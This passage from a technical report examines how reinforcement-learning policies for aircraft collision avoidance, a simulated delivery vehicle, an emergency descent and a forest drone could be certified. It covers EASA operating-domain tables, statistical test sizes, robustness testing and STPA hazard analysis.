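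The number of possible corner cases grows quickly as more parameters take rare values together. Cone and colleagues' network has 25 inputs, which gives 300 pairs and 2,300 groups of three. A tester can reasonably cover the pairs, but soon has to choose which larger groups to test. The ODD table is little help in choosing because it gives each attribute a separate distribution and does not record how attributes vary together.

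Suppose that 2% of encounters involve a steep climb, and that in 3% the system detects the other aircraft late. If the two are unrelated, they coincide in

0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006

of encounters, or 6 in 10,000. But a tracker may well be slow to pick up an aircraft that climbs fast. If it is late for half of all steep climbs, the combination occurs in 1% of encounters, or 100 in 10,000. The distribution column looks the same in both cases. A tester who draws each value separately from the table would run about 6 of these encounters where real traffic has 100, and would underestimate the failure rate if the policy handles them badly.

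The table also includes combinations of conditions that never occur, because in the DLR format, marking rows "included" includes every combination of them. If a table includes altitudes up to 41,000 feet and climbs of 6,000 feet per minute, the operating range includes both at once, though few airliners could climb that fast near the top of their altitude range. The applicant can either test these combinations or add rows to exclude them.

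Some dangerous states are neither edge cases nor corner cases under EASA's definitions, because none of their parameter values is rare on its own. For example, two aircraft at the same altitude with ten seconds left are about to collide. This combination almost never occurs under a good policy, but each value is common. Many aircraft cruise at the same altitude, and every encounter passes through the moment when ten seconds remain. An applicant could therefore cover every edge case and corner case without testing this combination. An applicant can avoid this gap by recording the joint distribution of, at minimum, the parameters that together determine how close the aircraft come. For collision avoidance, an encounter model can supply that distribution because it generates whole encounters from recorded traffic.

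### What the rules cover so far

The binding rules are still only proposed, and they leave out RL. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for the rulemaking, is based on Issue 02 of the Concept Paper. In November 2025, the agency published its first draft rules as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA presents them as a response to the EU's AI Act and expects them to keep safety at its current level. They cover supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns in data without being given the right answers. EASA plans to add RL in a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

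A second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. It had not appeared when AVweb published *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September 2026. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

RL has got further in the exploratory papers. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to RL and to systems with more authority than before. EASA measures that authority on a scale of AI levels:

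- **Level 1:** the system supports a person, who decides and acts.
- **Level 2:** the system can select and carry out actions, but a person oversees everything and can override it at any time.
- **Level 3:** the system has full authority to decide and act, either with a person monitoring from a distance (3A) or with nobody involved (3B).

The conflict-resolution adviser is at Level 1, and the autonomous version belongs at Level 3. The draft rules stop at Level 2, so they don't cover the autonomous version. If RL produced its policy, the rules would exclude it for that reason too.

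EASA handles harm through *assurance levels*, which rise with the damage a failure could do. These are separate from AI levels, since a Level 1 adviser can contribute to a collision and a Level 3 system might only sort maintenance records. According to the essay on Issue 03, applicants always carry out the first stage, the trustworthiness analysis, in full, while the depth of the remaining work depends on how critical the system is and how much authority it has. In the DLR method, the ConOps and the OD belong to the first stage and the ODD to the later work. Together, these imply that even a harmless tool needs a complete account of where people will use it, but that its developers need less evidence on how the learned component's data cover that range. This seems a sensible division, because an applicant needs a complete OD to know whether the tool is harmless.

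Under the idea of net safety benefit in Issue 03, a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall can have its required assurance level lowered by one. EASA would limit this, excluding the most catastrophic failures and leaving the decision to a special board. Even so, an overall improvement can hide a region where the risk has increased. Suppose that without a tool, aircraft lose separation in 3% of all encounters, whatever the climb rate. The hypothetical policy that fails in half of all steep climbs and nowhere else lowers the total to 1%, a large net benefit, but raises the risk in steep climbs from 3% to 50%. The board would need the benefit broken down by the rows of the ODD, and probably by combinations of rows, before it agreed to less scrutiny.

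In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, insists that people must remain the sole decision-makers and cautions against rules that could be read as giving AI operational authority. This matters for the operating range because a crew can take over when a Level 1 system meets conditions it was not built for. At Level 3B nobody can, so either the declared range must be complete or the system must detect when it is outside that range. But pilots can only step in if they notice the problem, and a pilot who sees confident advice on a display may not know that the other aircraft's climb rate is outside the ODD. Keeping pilots as the decision-makers therefore makes a visible warning at the boundary more important.

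The European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE are developing the industry standards ED-324 and ARP6983, which will set out a process for approving AI in safety-related aviation products. The standards describe the learned component's operating range much as EASA does. In February 2026, Werner and colleagues expected them to be first published that year.

The US Federal Aviation Administration, which began formal work on machine learning around 2022, learns from concrete applications and handles the open questions of each one in an issue paper. EASA wants general guidance in place before it approves the first systems. The American method ties requirements to real designs, but two applicants with similar systems may end up with differently written operating ranges, which would make their test results hard to compare. The two approaches may overlap for some time, because until binding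 rules exist, EASA can also apply its Concept Paper to a single certification project by agreeing special conditions for it. An RL applicant would have little other guidance during that period.

### A list of conditions does not describe a sequence

An ODD suits a component whose outputs do not affect its next input, such as a network that recognises runway signs. Several of the assumptions behind the table do not hold for an RL policy, because its actions change its next input.

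One assumption concerns the distribution column. Werner and colleagues explain that claims about how well a model generalises hold only if the data in use come from the same distribution as the development data and each sample is drawn independently. Successive states in an encounter are far from independent. If a tester runs 10,000 encounters of 60 seconds and records the state every second, the file contains 600,000 states but only 10,000 independent samples. Treating every state as independent would overstate the sample size by a factor of 60.

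The distribution also depends on the policy. For a cell *s* of the state space and episodes of T steps, the share of time spent in the cell is

d_π(s) = (1/T) · Σₜ P(sₜ is in s | π)

where π is the policy. Changing the policy changes the distribution, even if the traffic stays the same. Suppose that two aircraft are level with each other and one policy advises a climb of 1,500 feet per minute when 40 seconds remain, while another waits until 15 seconds remain. Ignoring the pilot's reaction time, with ten seconds left the first policy has put 750 feet between the aircraft and the second only 125. Being less than 200 feet apart at that moment is routine under the late policy and almost unknown under the early one. No table written before training could have shown which of the two distributions to expect.

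EASA's Issue 02, however, makes a correct and complete ODD a prerequisite for good data sets, so the ODD has to come first. This order works when engineers collect the data, but in RL the policy generates much of its own data as it trains. The applicant could address this by dividing the table's rows into two groups. Some rows describe the environment: how often aircraft meet, how fast they climb, how long pilots take to respond, and how large the tracker errors are. The applicant can fill in these rows from recorded flights before training. Other rows, such as the altitude difference with ten seconds left, describe what happens once the policy starts to act. The applicant can declare a range for these in advance, but can measure the distribution only by running the frozen policy, and must measure it again after any retraining.

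Ranges raise a similar problem, because a state can lie inside every range and still be unlike those the policy normally reaches. In Lan and colleagues' relay experiment, policies that almost never fell in ordinary tests often fell when they took over a humanoid robot from another policy. A table of joint angles and speeds wide enough to cover one policy's movements might well have put many of the handover states inside the expected range.

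A policy can also take the system outside its operational design domain (ODD). Suppose the ODD stops at 41,000 feet and an aircraft at 40,500 feet is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. After 25 seconds, it is at 41,125 feet, outside the ODD, even though the policy gave all its advice while the aircraft was inside. An image classifier leaves its ODD when its surroundings change, and a monitor can then reject the image. When a policy leaves its ODD in the middle of a manoeuvre, switching it off may be more dangerous than leaving it on, because the policy's own advice created the situation the aircraft is in.

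A range for RL therefore needs a condition on whole episodes. Let f be the model that computes the next state, and let wₜ stand for whatever the world does at step t, such as a gust or a turn by the other aircraft. The states then follow

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ), wₜ)

and the condition is that every sₜ stays inside the ODD until the episode ends, for every permitted starting state and every permitted sequence of disturbances. If a test breaks the condition, the developers have to retrain the policy, widen the ODD and its tests, or stop the system from starting so close to the boundary.

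The permitted sequences of conditions also have to be defined, and ranges alone are a poor way to do it. A row that allows vertical rates from −6,000 to 6,000 feet per minute would let the other aircraft jump from one extreme to the other every second. No aircraft can do that, so the table needs a limit on how fast the rate can change. It also needs to include how long conditions last. If it records only whether the radio link works, a one-second dropout and a 40-second dropout are the same condition, even though the policy has to act without data from the link for much longer in the second case.

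Even modest limits leave many possible sequences of manoeuvres. If an intruder can climb, descend or stay level, and can change its choice every five seconds for a minute, there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible sequences from a single starting state. A simulator running 1,000 encounters a second could test them all in about nine minutes. Adding a second intruder with the same choices raises the number to 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, which would take almost nine years to test.

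The same problems can arise with supervised learning. The networks in PYCASX learned to reproduce an existing table, but their advice changes where the aircraft will be a few seconds later, so testing inputs separately can miss the same failures. Any learned component that acts repeatedly on the same aircraft needs an operating range that covers episodes. An applicant using supervised learning for such a component could satisfy a literal reading of the ODD table without providing that range.

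## A simulated delivery vehicle: how many random tests support a claim

Once an operating range covers whole episodes, a tester can draw episodes from it at random, run them and count the failures. Whether the count supports a claim depends on how many episodes the tester ran and how close the observed failure rate is to the claimed limit.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with enough numbers for a reader to check it. Its framework, AMLAS-RL, comes from the University of York and adapts an existing method of building safety arguments for machine learning components to suit RL.

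In the example, a simulated vehicle carries goods to a destination. The area contains one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, and every position changes at random from mission to mission. Three sets of 16 range sensors detect the destination, the zones and the obstacle, and the policy uses these 48 readings to set the speed of each of two wheels. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step whatever it does, so no mission lasts longer than 250 steps.

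The vehicle has three safety requirements:

- It must reach the destination before its energy runs out, with a probability of at least 60%.
- It must not spend more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, because a hazard analysis found that about 20 steps in total could put the goods at substantial risk.
- It must not collide with the obstacle in more than 10% of missions, because people who retrieve a damaged vehicle are at risk themselves.

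### Two teams and three checks

The development team trained the policy with a reward for getting closer to the destination, a penalty of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and a penalty of 10 for a collision. It then ran 1,000 missions with random positions. The vehicle reached the destination in 60.2% of them, spent an average of 15.94 steps in unsafe zones and collided in 7.56%. The collision rate can't be exact, because 7.56% of 1,000 missions is 75.6 collisions. The team judged these results good enough and handed the policy over.

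A separate verification team had written its own test plan, which the developers could not see while they worked. This guards against the problem in Cone and colleagues' collision avoidance study, where the team tuned and evaluated the policy on the same encounters. For this vehicle, hiding the plan is a stronger safeguard than the requirement in the University of York's *Verification of the learned model* that test data not overlap with the training data. Random placement almost never produces the same arrangement twice, so any new set of missions would meet that requirement, even if it contained only the kinds of situation the developers had in mind.

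The verification team first ran 500 missions with random positions, then 250 in which the vehicle started between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Finally, it ran 5,000 missions to build a simplified model of the vehicle's behaviour, and analysed the model with a program called PRISM.

Random missions seldom start that close to the obstacle. The ring between 0.2 and 0.3 metres has an area of about 0.16 square metres. If the vehicle worked in a square 3 metres across (an invented size), it would start in the ring in fewer than 2% of missions, or about nine times in 500.

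In the random missions, all three results were within their limits. In the targeted missions, the success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle cannot meet the first two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and they advise revising the training and test plans.

### What 500 missions can establish

Imrie and colleagues compare each result directly with its limit. But another 500 random missions would give a slightly different percentage, and the comparison ignores this. A *confidence interval* takes it into account. If p̂ is the observed share and n the number of missions, the usual approximate 95% interval is

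p̂ ± 1.96 · √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. The table adds them to the published results.

| Check | Reached destination | 95% interval | Collided | 95% interval | Average steps in unsafe zones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random missions | 60.8% | 56.5% to 65.1% | 5.4% | 3.4% to 7.4% | 15.51 |
| 250 missions started near the obstacle | 57.6% | 51.5% to 63.7% | 7.6% | 4.3% to 10.9% | 23.48 |
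| Model built from 5,000 missions | 60.4% | 59.0% to 61.8% | 5.8% | 5.2% to 6.4% | 17.52 |

The random missions do not establish that the vehicle's success rate is at least 60%. The vehicle succeeded 304 times, four more than the minimum of 300, and the lower end of the interval is 56.5%. A vehicle with a true rate of exactly 60% would succeed at least 304 times in about 37% of such test sets.

The number of missions needed depends mostly on the margin between the result and the limit. Halving the margin quadruples the number. Here the margin is 0.8 percentage points. If the observed rate stayed at 60.8%, it would take about 10,000 missions to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 60%, or about 14,300 for the whole two-sided interval to be above 60%. But even if the true rate is 60.8%, a test of 10,000 missions would have only about a 50% chance of supporting the claim, because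 the observed rate would fall below 60.8% about half the time. For an 80% chance, the team would need about 23,000 missions.

The targeted missions do not show that the success rate is below 60% either. Their interval includes 60%, and it overlaps so much with the interval for the random missions that starting near the obstacle may not affect success. It is also unclear whether the first requirement applies to these missions separately, because a 60% probability of success over all missions allows some kinds of mission to succeed less often than others. The people who write the requirement have to decide whether each kind must meet it.

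The collision result from the random missions does hold, because the whole interval lies below 10%. Only 500 missions were needed to show this because the observed rate was far below the limit. Near the obstacle, 250 missions are too few to rule out a true rate above 10%, even though the observed rate was 7.6%.

### An average cannot show that no mission exceeds a limit

The second requirement limits the time that the vehicle spends in unsafe zones on any mission, but the published result is an average over all missions. An average of 15.51 steps over 500 missions is a total of 7,755 steps. The vehicle might have stayed below 20 steps on every mission, or it might have spent 21 steps in unsafe zones on each of 369 missions, which adds up to 7,749. It might also have been stuck in an unsafe zone for all 250 steps of 31 missions and avoided the zones in the rest, which would give about the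 same average but ruin the goods in 6% of missions.

The vehicle may well get stuck. In the random missions, 60.8% of vehicles arrived, 5.4% collided, and the other 33.8% ran out of energy. Successful missions in the developers' tests ended with an average of 161 units of energy left, so they took only about 89 steps. About a third of the random missions therefore lasted nearly three times as long as a typical successful one, and the vehicle still didn't arrive.

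An average above the limit is more informative, because it means that at least one mission exceeded the limit. The average was 23.48 over 250 missions of at most 250 steps each, so at least four missions must have broken the requirement. This is the only clear failure in the targeted tests, and no confidence interval is needed to establish it.

The verification team could have settled the matter by counting the missions that spent more than 20 steps in unsafe zones. The requirement also needs a tolerable rate of exceptions, which the other two requirements have. As written, it allows none, and no finite number of random missions can show that exceptions never occur.

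### What the model check adds

The third check describes each moment of a mission by four values: whether the vehicle is travelling, in an unsafe zone, damaged or at its destination; how much energy it has left; and its distances from the obstacle and from the unsafe zones. The 5,000 missions supply the probability that one combination of values follows another. PRISM then calculates the probability of arriving before the energy runs out, the probability of a collision, and the expected time in unsafe zones. (The printed formulas mix up the labels for arrival and collision. Taken literally, they would require a collision in at least 60% of missions.)

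For these three quantities, the model probably adds nothing to simple counting. If its probabilities are the observed frequencies from the 5,000 missions, the same share of missions moves between any two states in the model as in the data, so the same share reaches the destination. The table therefore presents 60.4% as the result of 5,000 missions. This is the most precise figure in the study, but its interval still includes 60%.

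A model is more useful for questions on which few missions provide direct evidence, such as the chance of arriving from a point near the obstacle with half the energy gone. But the four values do not include the direction of travel, so the model gives the same chance whether the vehicle is driving towards the obstacle or away from it. Imrie and colleagues advise developers to check whether a simplified model still captures the important elements of the system.

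### When no test fails

The acceptable rate of dangerous failures is much lower than 10%, and a good system may pass every test. The usual formula for the interval is then unsuitable, because p̂ = 0 gives an interval of zero width, which would imply that the system never fails.

There is a simple way round this. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the tester needs enough tests that a system with that rate would get through all of them no more than 5% of the time:

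(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. So 500 missions without a collision would show a collision rate below 0.6%, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000. Uesato and colleagues' rule of thumb, at least 1/p episodes, is a bare minimum, because a system that fails at rate p has a 37% chance of completing that many without a failure.

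The rule applies only if no test fails. With one failure, the tester needs about 4.7/p tests for the same confidence, and with two, about 6.3/p. If the developers repair the policy after a failure, they have to restart the count, because the earlier tests were of a different policy.

Aviation engineers traditionally aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same rule, testing would have to cover 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 342,000 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would need about 342 years.

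### The dispute over very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, made this argument about ordinary software long before anyone proposed RL for aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software because the methods would require an impractical amount of testing. They also examined two ways to reduce the number of tests needed.

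Reliability growth models extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers remove faults. Butler and Finelli found that these models do not remove the need for excessive testing.

The other was to run several separately written programs at once, on the assumption that they fail independently. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are unrelated, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if one in every 1,000 failures of the first program coincides with a failure of the second, both fail together once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. Seeing one such coincidence would take about 100 million hours of testing. The assumption looks even weaker for RL, since two policies trained in the same simulator both lack experience of whatever the simulator leaves out.

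In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue that software might well be good enough for the most critical tasks, but that the difficulty more often lies in demonstrating it. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

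A Bayesian calculation, which starts from a judgement about the failure rate and updates it with the test results, gives an idea of how modest. Suppose that all failure rates λ seem equally plausible before testing. After t hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another t hours is

∫₀^∞ t·e^(−λt) · e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2

So 10,000 hours of faultless testing give even odds of another 10,000 faultless hours. They support hardly any claim about a billion.

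The calculation assumes that the tester knows nothing beforehand, and the most promising reply is that engineers usually know something. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) accept that claims about safety are rarely certain and expect expert judgement to remain important. They therefore want to treat the expert's confidence formally.

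A simple worst-case calculation shows why the confidence matters. Suppose that an engineer is 99.9% sure that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 missions. If it failed in every mission in the remaining 0.1% of cases, the overall probability of failure would be

0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.0011

which is 11 times the engineer's figure. Almost all of it comes from the doubt. A few successful tests would help a great deal here, because they quickly rule out a system that fails every time. Ruling out one that fails once in 1,000 missions takes thousands of tests, and to claim one failure in a billion hours the engineer would need to remove nearly all doubt by other means. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, call for formal mathematical methods in such cases and for systems designed simply enough to make those methods workable.

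Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Because it is not always practical, standards are unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk. This is compatible with Butler and Finelli's conclusion, which concerns life-critical software. Testing can easily check whether a delivery vehicle stays within a limit of collisions in 10% of missions, and even a limit of 1 in 100,000 would take only 300,000 simulated missions.

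According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating software at the standard's most demanding level. Another part of the standard warns that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way. Although passing the tests leaves most of the reliability claim unsupported at that level, they are still worth running because they can expose a system that falls far short.

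### Random sampling from a defined domain

Every calculation so far assumes that the tests are a random sample of what the system will meet in use. The Austrian certification company TÜV AUSTRIA and researchers in Linz base an audit scheme on this assumption in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025). Under the scheme, the applicant provides a definition of the application domain, minimum performance requirements based on the risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from the domain.

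The definition has three parts. The first describes the intended use and the second gives the technical requirements for the inputs; both resemble the European aviation documents. The third describes how to draw a sample, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test. The sampling method determines what the test score means. In Schweighofer and colleagues' example, a system looks for scratches on metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. In a simple random sample, the system can score 80% by classifying every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the sample contains equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means that the system classifies at least 60% of the red parts correctly.

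The delivery vehicle's test plan places every object at random, with all free positions equally likely. A real site may differ. For example, if vehicles often load their goods beside a pillar, many missions start near an obstacle. If the published success rates are accurate, the overall rate drops below 60% once more than a quarter of missions start near one. The 60.8% figure therefore applies only to this way of placing objects, and a buyer would have to check whether it matches the site.

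Schweighofer and colleagues also set a stricter standard of proof than Imrie and colleagues do. They assume that the system is not good enough and pass it only if its result would be unlikely under that assumption. In their example, the requirement is 90% accuracy. A score of 94% on 100 samples fails, because a system with a true accuracy of 90% would score at least that well about 12% of the time. The same score on 200 samples passes, because that probability falls to about 3%, below their chosen limit of 5%.

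By this standard, the delivery vehicle would have needed about 319 successes in 500 missions, or 63.8%. A vehicle with a true success rate of 62% meets the requirement but would have only about a 22% chance of reaching 319 in a test this small. More missions would improve its chances, so the applicant has a good reason to run them. If the observed rate only had to reach 60%, a vehicle with a true rate below 60% would be more likely to pass a small test than a large one.

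Repeated attempts weaken any such test. Under AMLAS-RL, developers whose policy fails return to an earlier stage and then test a new one. Suppose each new policy has a true success rate of 58%, and passing requires at least 300 successes in 500 missions. Each policy then has about a 19% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one of five passes is about two in three.

Schweighofer and colleagues describe a way to keep the total risk of a false pass at, say, 5%. The auditor divides the 5% among the planned attempts, perhaps 1% for each of five. If a policy passes, the auditor adds its allowance to the next one's, so the second policy would have a limit of 2%. If a policy fails, its allowance is lost and the next has only its own 1%, so a developer who keeps failing never gets an easier test.

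Random sampling gives a result that has a known margin of error and that an outsider can reproduce, and it prevents the applicant from picking the cases. But Schweighofer and colleagues call it an illusion that one can judge a complex AI system by performance tests alone, and their auditors also examine its design, data and monitoring. A random sample also does not replace the 250 targeted missions.

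### From labelled examples to whole missions

The first edition of the Austrian scheme, *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), covers only low-risk supervised learning and expressly excludes RL. The 2025 edition does not repeat the exclusion, but its worked examples of performance tests still use tasks in which every input has a correct answer.

Winter and colleagues use AlphaGo, an RL program that plays the board game Go, to explain the exclusion. Nobody can say whether each of its moves is the best one. An auditor who forbade moves that look silly could make the program worse, because such a move may turn out to win the game. They conclude that RL needs a different way of measuring performance.

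For many safety requirements, the tester can avoid this problem by judging whole episodes. The tester doesn't know the correct wheel speeds for the delivery vehicle at every step, but can check whether it arrived, collided or stayed too long in an unsafe zone. The binomial test then works as before, except that each trial is a whole mission, however many steps it contains, instead of a labelled image.

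The sampling rule also has to change. An RL policy influences most of the states it encounters, so the rule can only specify how to draw the starting state and the factors the policy does not control, such as gusts of wind or the movements of other vehicles.

The hardest change concerns where the samples come from. One typical mistake that Schweighofer and colleagues list from their audits is simulating certain operating conditions with image filters instead of collecting real images under those conditions. In RL, conditions are normally simulated. Imrie and colleagues assume that their simulator captures the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, which is true by definition as long as the vehicle exists only in the simulator. They plan to repeat the study with a physical robot.

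For a fixed system, Schweighofer and colleagues give a limit on how much a change of conditions can matter. Applied to failure rates over whole episodes, it becomes

|P_fail(real) − P_fail(simulated)| ≤ d

where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to any one set of episodes. If d is 0.02, a simulated collision rate of 5.4% could be as high as 7.4% in reality, still within the vehicle's limit of 10%.

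Because of the same limit, fast simulators do not overcome Butler and Finelli's objection. If 100 machines each simulated 1,000 one-minute encounters a second, they could get through 3 billion hours in about three weeks. But all those hours could pass without a failure if the simulator leaves out a situation that arises once in a million hours and in which the policy always fails. The real system would then fail 1,000 times in every billion hours.

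## Two vehicle controllers: severe conditions chosen by engineers

Random missions seldom include the hardest conditions, so engineers also choose severe conditions themselves. Two research teams did this for simulated vehicles. One varied the conditions of a high-speed descent until the policy failed. The other started with the accidents it wanted to prevent and worked backward to their possible causes.

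### An emergency descent from 30 kilometres

In *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI*, Raz, Nolan and colleagues used PPO to train a policy for an emergency descent. A passenger vehicle without engine power, flying level at an altitude of 30 km and a speed of 3 km per second, must descend to 3 km as fast as possible. The policy receives the time, altitude, speed and flight path angle (how steeply the vehicle climbs or descends). Once a second, it selects one of 11 angles of attack (the angle at which the vehicle meets the air), from −20° to 20° in steps of 4°.

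The training descents varied in starting altitude, speed and flight path angle. Starting altitude followed a bell-shaped distribution centered on 30 km with a standard deviation of 5 km, so about two thirds of descents started between 25 and 35 km. The standard deviation was 0.5 km per second for speed and 2.5° for flight path angle.

Raz and colleagues then listed where conditions in use could differ from what the policy expects. The vehicle could start somewhere else, the flight control system could miss the angle that the policy commands, and the sensors could report a wrong altitude. An error in the angle or the reading could be small and continual, or it could be a sudden fault of a certain size and duration. The team turned this list into six series of tests:

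1. a different starting altitude, speed or flight path angle, one at a time, by up to 40%;
2. different values of all three together;
3. a fixed angle of attack for 5 seconds in place of the commanded one;
4. a random error in the commanded angle;
5. a false altitude reading for 10 seconds;
6. false altitude readings at random moments, between half and three times the true altitude, for 5 seconds each.

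For the second series, the team widened the distributions. The standard deviation of the starting altitude rose from 5 to 8 km, that of the speed from 0.5 to 0.8 km per second, and that of the flight path angle from 2.5° to 5.33°. This made extreme starts more common. About 11% of descents started above 40 km, compared with about 2% in training. Because a bell-shaped distribution has no sharp edge, the tests did not leave the training range at any definite point.

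The team drew 50 starts by *Latin hypercube sampling*, which divides the distribution of each input into 50 slices of equal probability and takes one value from each slice. Ordinary random sampling would leave about 18 of the 50 altitude slices empty. Latin hypercube sampling covers the range of each input but can miss combinations of inputs. For example, five of the 50 starts are in the highest tenth of altitudes and five are in the highest tenth of speeds. If the method pairs the values at random, there is about a 58% chance that no start is in both groups.

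### Where the descent failed

The results give a passing region and a failing region for each factor.

| What varied | No failures reported | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting altitude | Within 5% of 30 km | Further away, especially higher |
| Starting speed | Within 20% of 3 km per second | Further away |
| Flight path angle at the start | Within 10% | Further away |
| Random error in the angle of attack | Up to 2° | Up to 4° |
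| Fixed angle of attack for 5 seconds | In the first 20 seconds | After 25 seconds |
| False altitude reading | In the first 20 seconds, if below twice the true altitude | Between 20 and 40 seconds, if it lasted at least 10 seconds |

The first row is the most important. A deviation of 5% from 30 km is 1.5 km, so the policy was fully reliable only from 28.5 to 31.5 km. More than three quarters of its training descents had started outside that band. An applicant who declared an operating range of 20 to 40 km because training covered it would have included conditions in which the policy fails. Even inside the narrow band, 50 missions without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

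The percentages are hard to interpret for the flight path angle, because its normal value is 0° and 10% of zero is zero. An applicant would have to state that limit in degrees.

The boundary for the angle of attack is also less certain than it looks. Raz and colleagues saw a failure with errors of up to 4° after 1,000 runs, but they do not say how many runs they did with errors of up to 2°. Showing that errors of up to 2° cause failure in fewer than 1 in 1,000 descents would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. They give the tolerance as "within ±4°", which is safe only if it means some value below 4°. A supplier who read this as allowing errors of 4° could deliver a flight control system that makes the descent fail.

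This kind of result is still useful because it turns a weakness of the policy into a requirement for another component. The timing results can do the same. The presentation *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI* (Raz, Ezra and Williams, 2021) reports that the policy could not recover from an angle held fixed between 25 and 30 seconds. The normal descent takes 35.5 seconds, which leaves the policy about five seconds to level out. A designer could require the flight control system to detect a stuck command faster in the last part of the descent. More tests between 20 and 25 seconds are needed to establish where that part begins.

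False altitude readings harmed performance less than real differences in starting altitude. A false reading changes only what the policy observes, while a different starting altitude changes how the vehicle flies, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on the other. Raz and colleagues also used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to an output, and found that altitude influenced the policy's choices most. This finding fits the test results but does not explain why the policy fails when the vehicle starts at a high altitude.

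All six series measure only whether the vehicle completed the descent, so a run might count as a success even if a disturbance doubled its time. Speed also matters in an emergency, and even from the normal start the policy took 35.5 seconds, compared with 27.1 for the mathematically optimal descent.

### From a possible accident to a test

Raz and colleagues took their factors from a general list for aerospace systems, so their tests do not show which accident a false altitude reading could cause. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson, connects such errors to the accidents they could cause.

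The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) begins with *losses*, outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death or a failed mission. A *hazard* is a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of surrounding conditions. Two aircraft flying too close together are in a hazardous state even if most such encounters end harmlessly. Wind is not a hazard in this sense, because engineers cannot control it.

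Analysts then draw the *control structure*, which shows what commands what and what feedback returns. For each command, they look for *unsafe control actions*, which are cases where the command is missing when the system needs it, is given when it does harm, comes too early or too late, or lasts for the wrong length of time. Finally, they write *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe action might occur or why a safe command might have no effect.

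*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft about to land. The loss is a crash, and the unsafe control action is a command to disable the thruster while the craft is still in the air. In the loss scenario, the legs vibrate as they unfold, a sensor registers a touchdown, and the computer records the craft as landed. Every component works as designed, so a search for broken parts would miss the problem. Engineers can test for this scenario by sending the computer a false touchdown signal at different heights and checking that the thruster stays on.

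Analysts use STPA to find the worst case in terms of harm. They keep an unsafe action on the list if it could lead to a loss, however unlikely the action is, and they do not estimate how often that would happen.

### A delivery drone among trees

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) at Michigan Technological University adapted the method to RL in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, with funding from the US Army. Their qualification process has seven steps, from writing requirements through training and evaluation to use in a larger system. Engineers repeat the process for each candidate algorithm and add new requirements based on experience in use. The process uses RL-STPA for hazard analysis.

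Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) describe that analysis in full in *RL-STPA* and apply it to a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. They modelled the drone on the Crazyflie 2.0, a quadcopter about the size of a hand, and trained its policy with PPO for 20 million time steps. The drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 metres per second and deliver within half a metre of the target.

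Conventional drone software has separate components for navigation and obstacle avoidance, which analysts can draw in a control structure. A single neural network has no such components, so Senczyszyn and colleagues divided the mission into three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They published results for the obstacle avoidance phase, in which the drone starts at a fixed distance from a tree and has to reach a point on the other side.

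| Step | Entry for the drone |
|---|---|
| Loss | Injury to a person, damage to property or the drone, or a failed mission |
| Hazard | The drone comes closer than 0.25 metres to an obstacle |
| Unsafe control action | The policy steers away from the obstacle too weakly |
| Loss scenario | Wind pushes the drone while it flies round a tree |
| Test | 20 flights past one tree in a wind of 9 metres per second |

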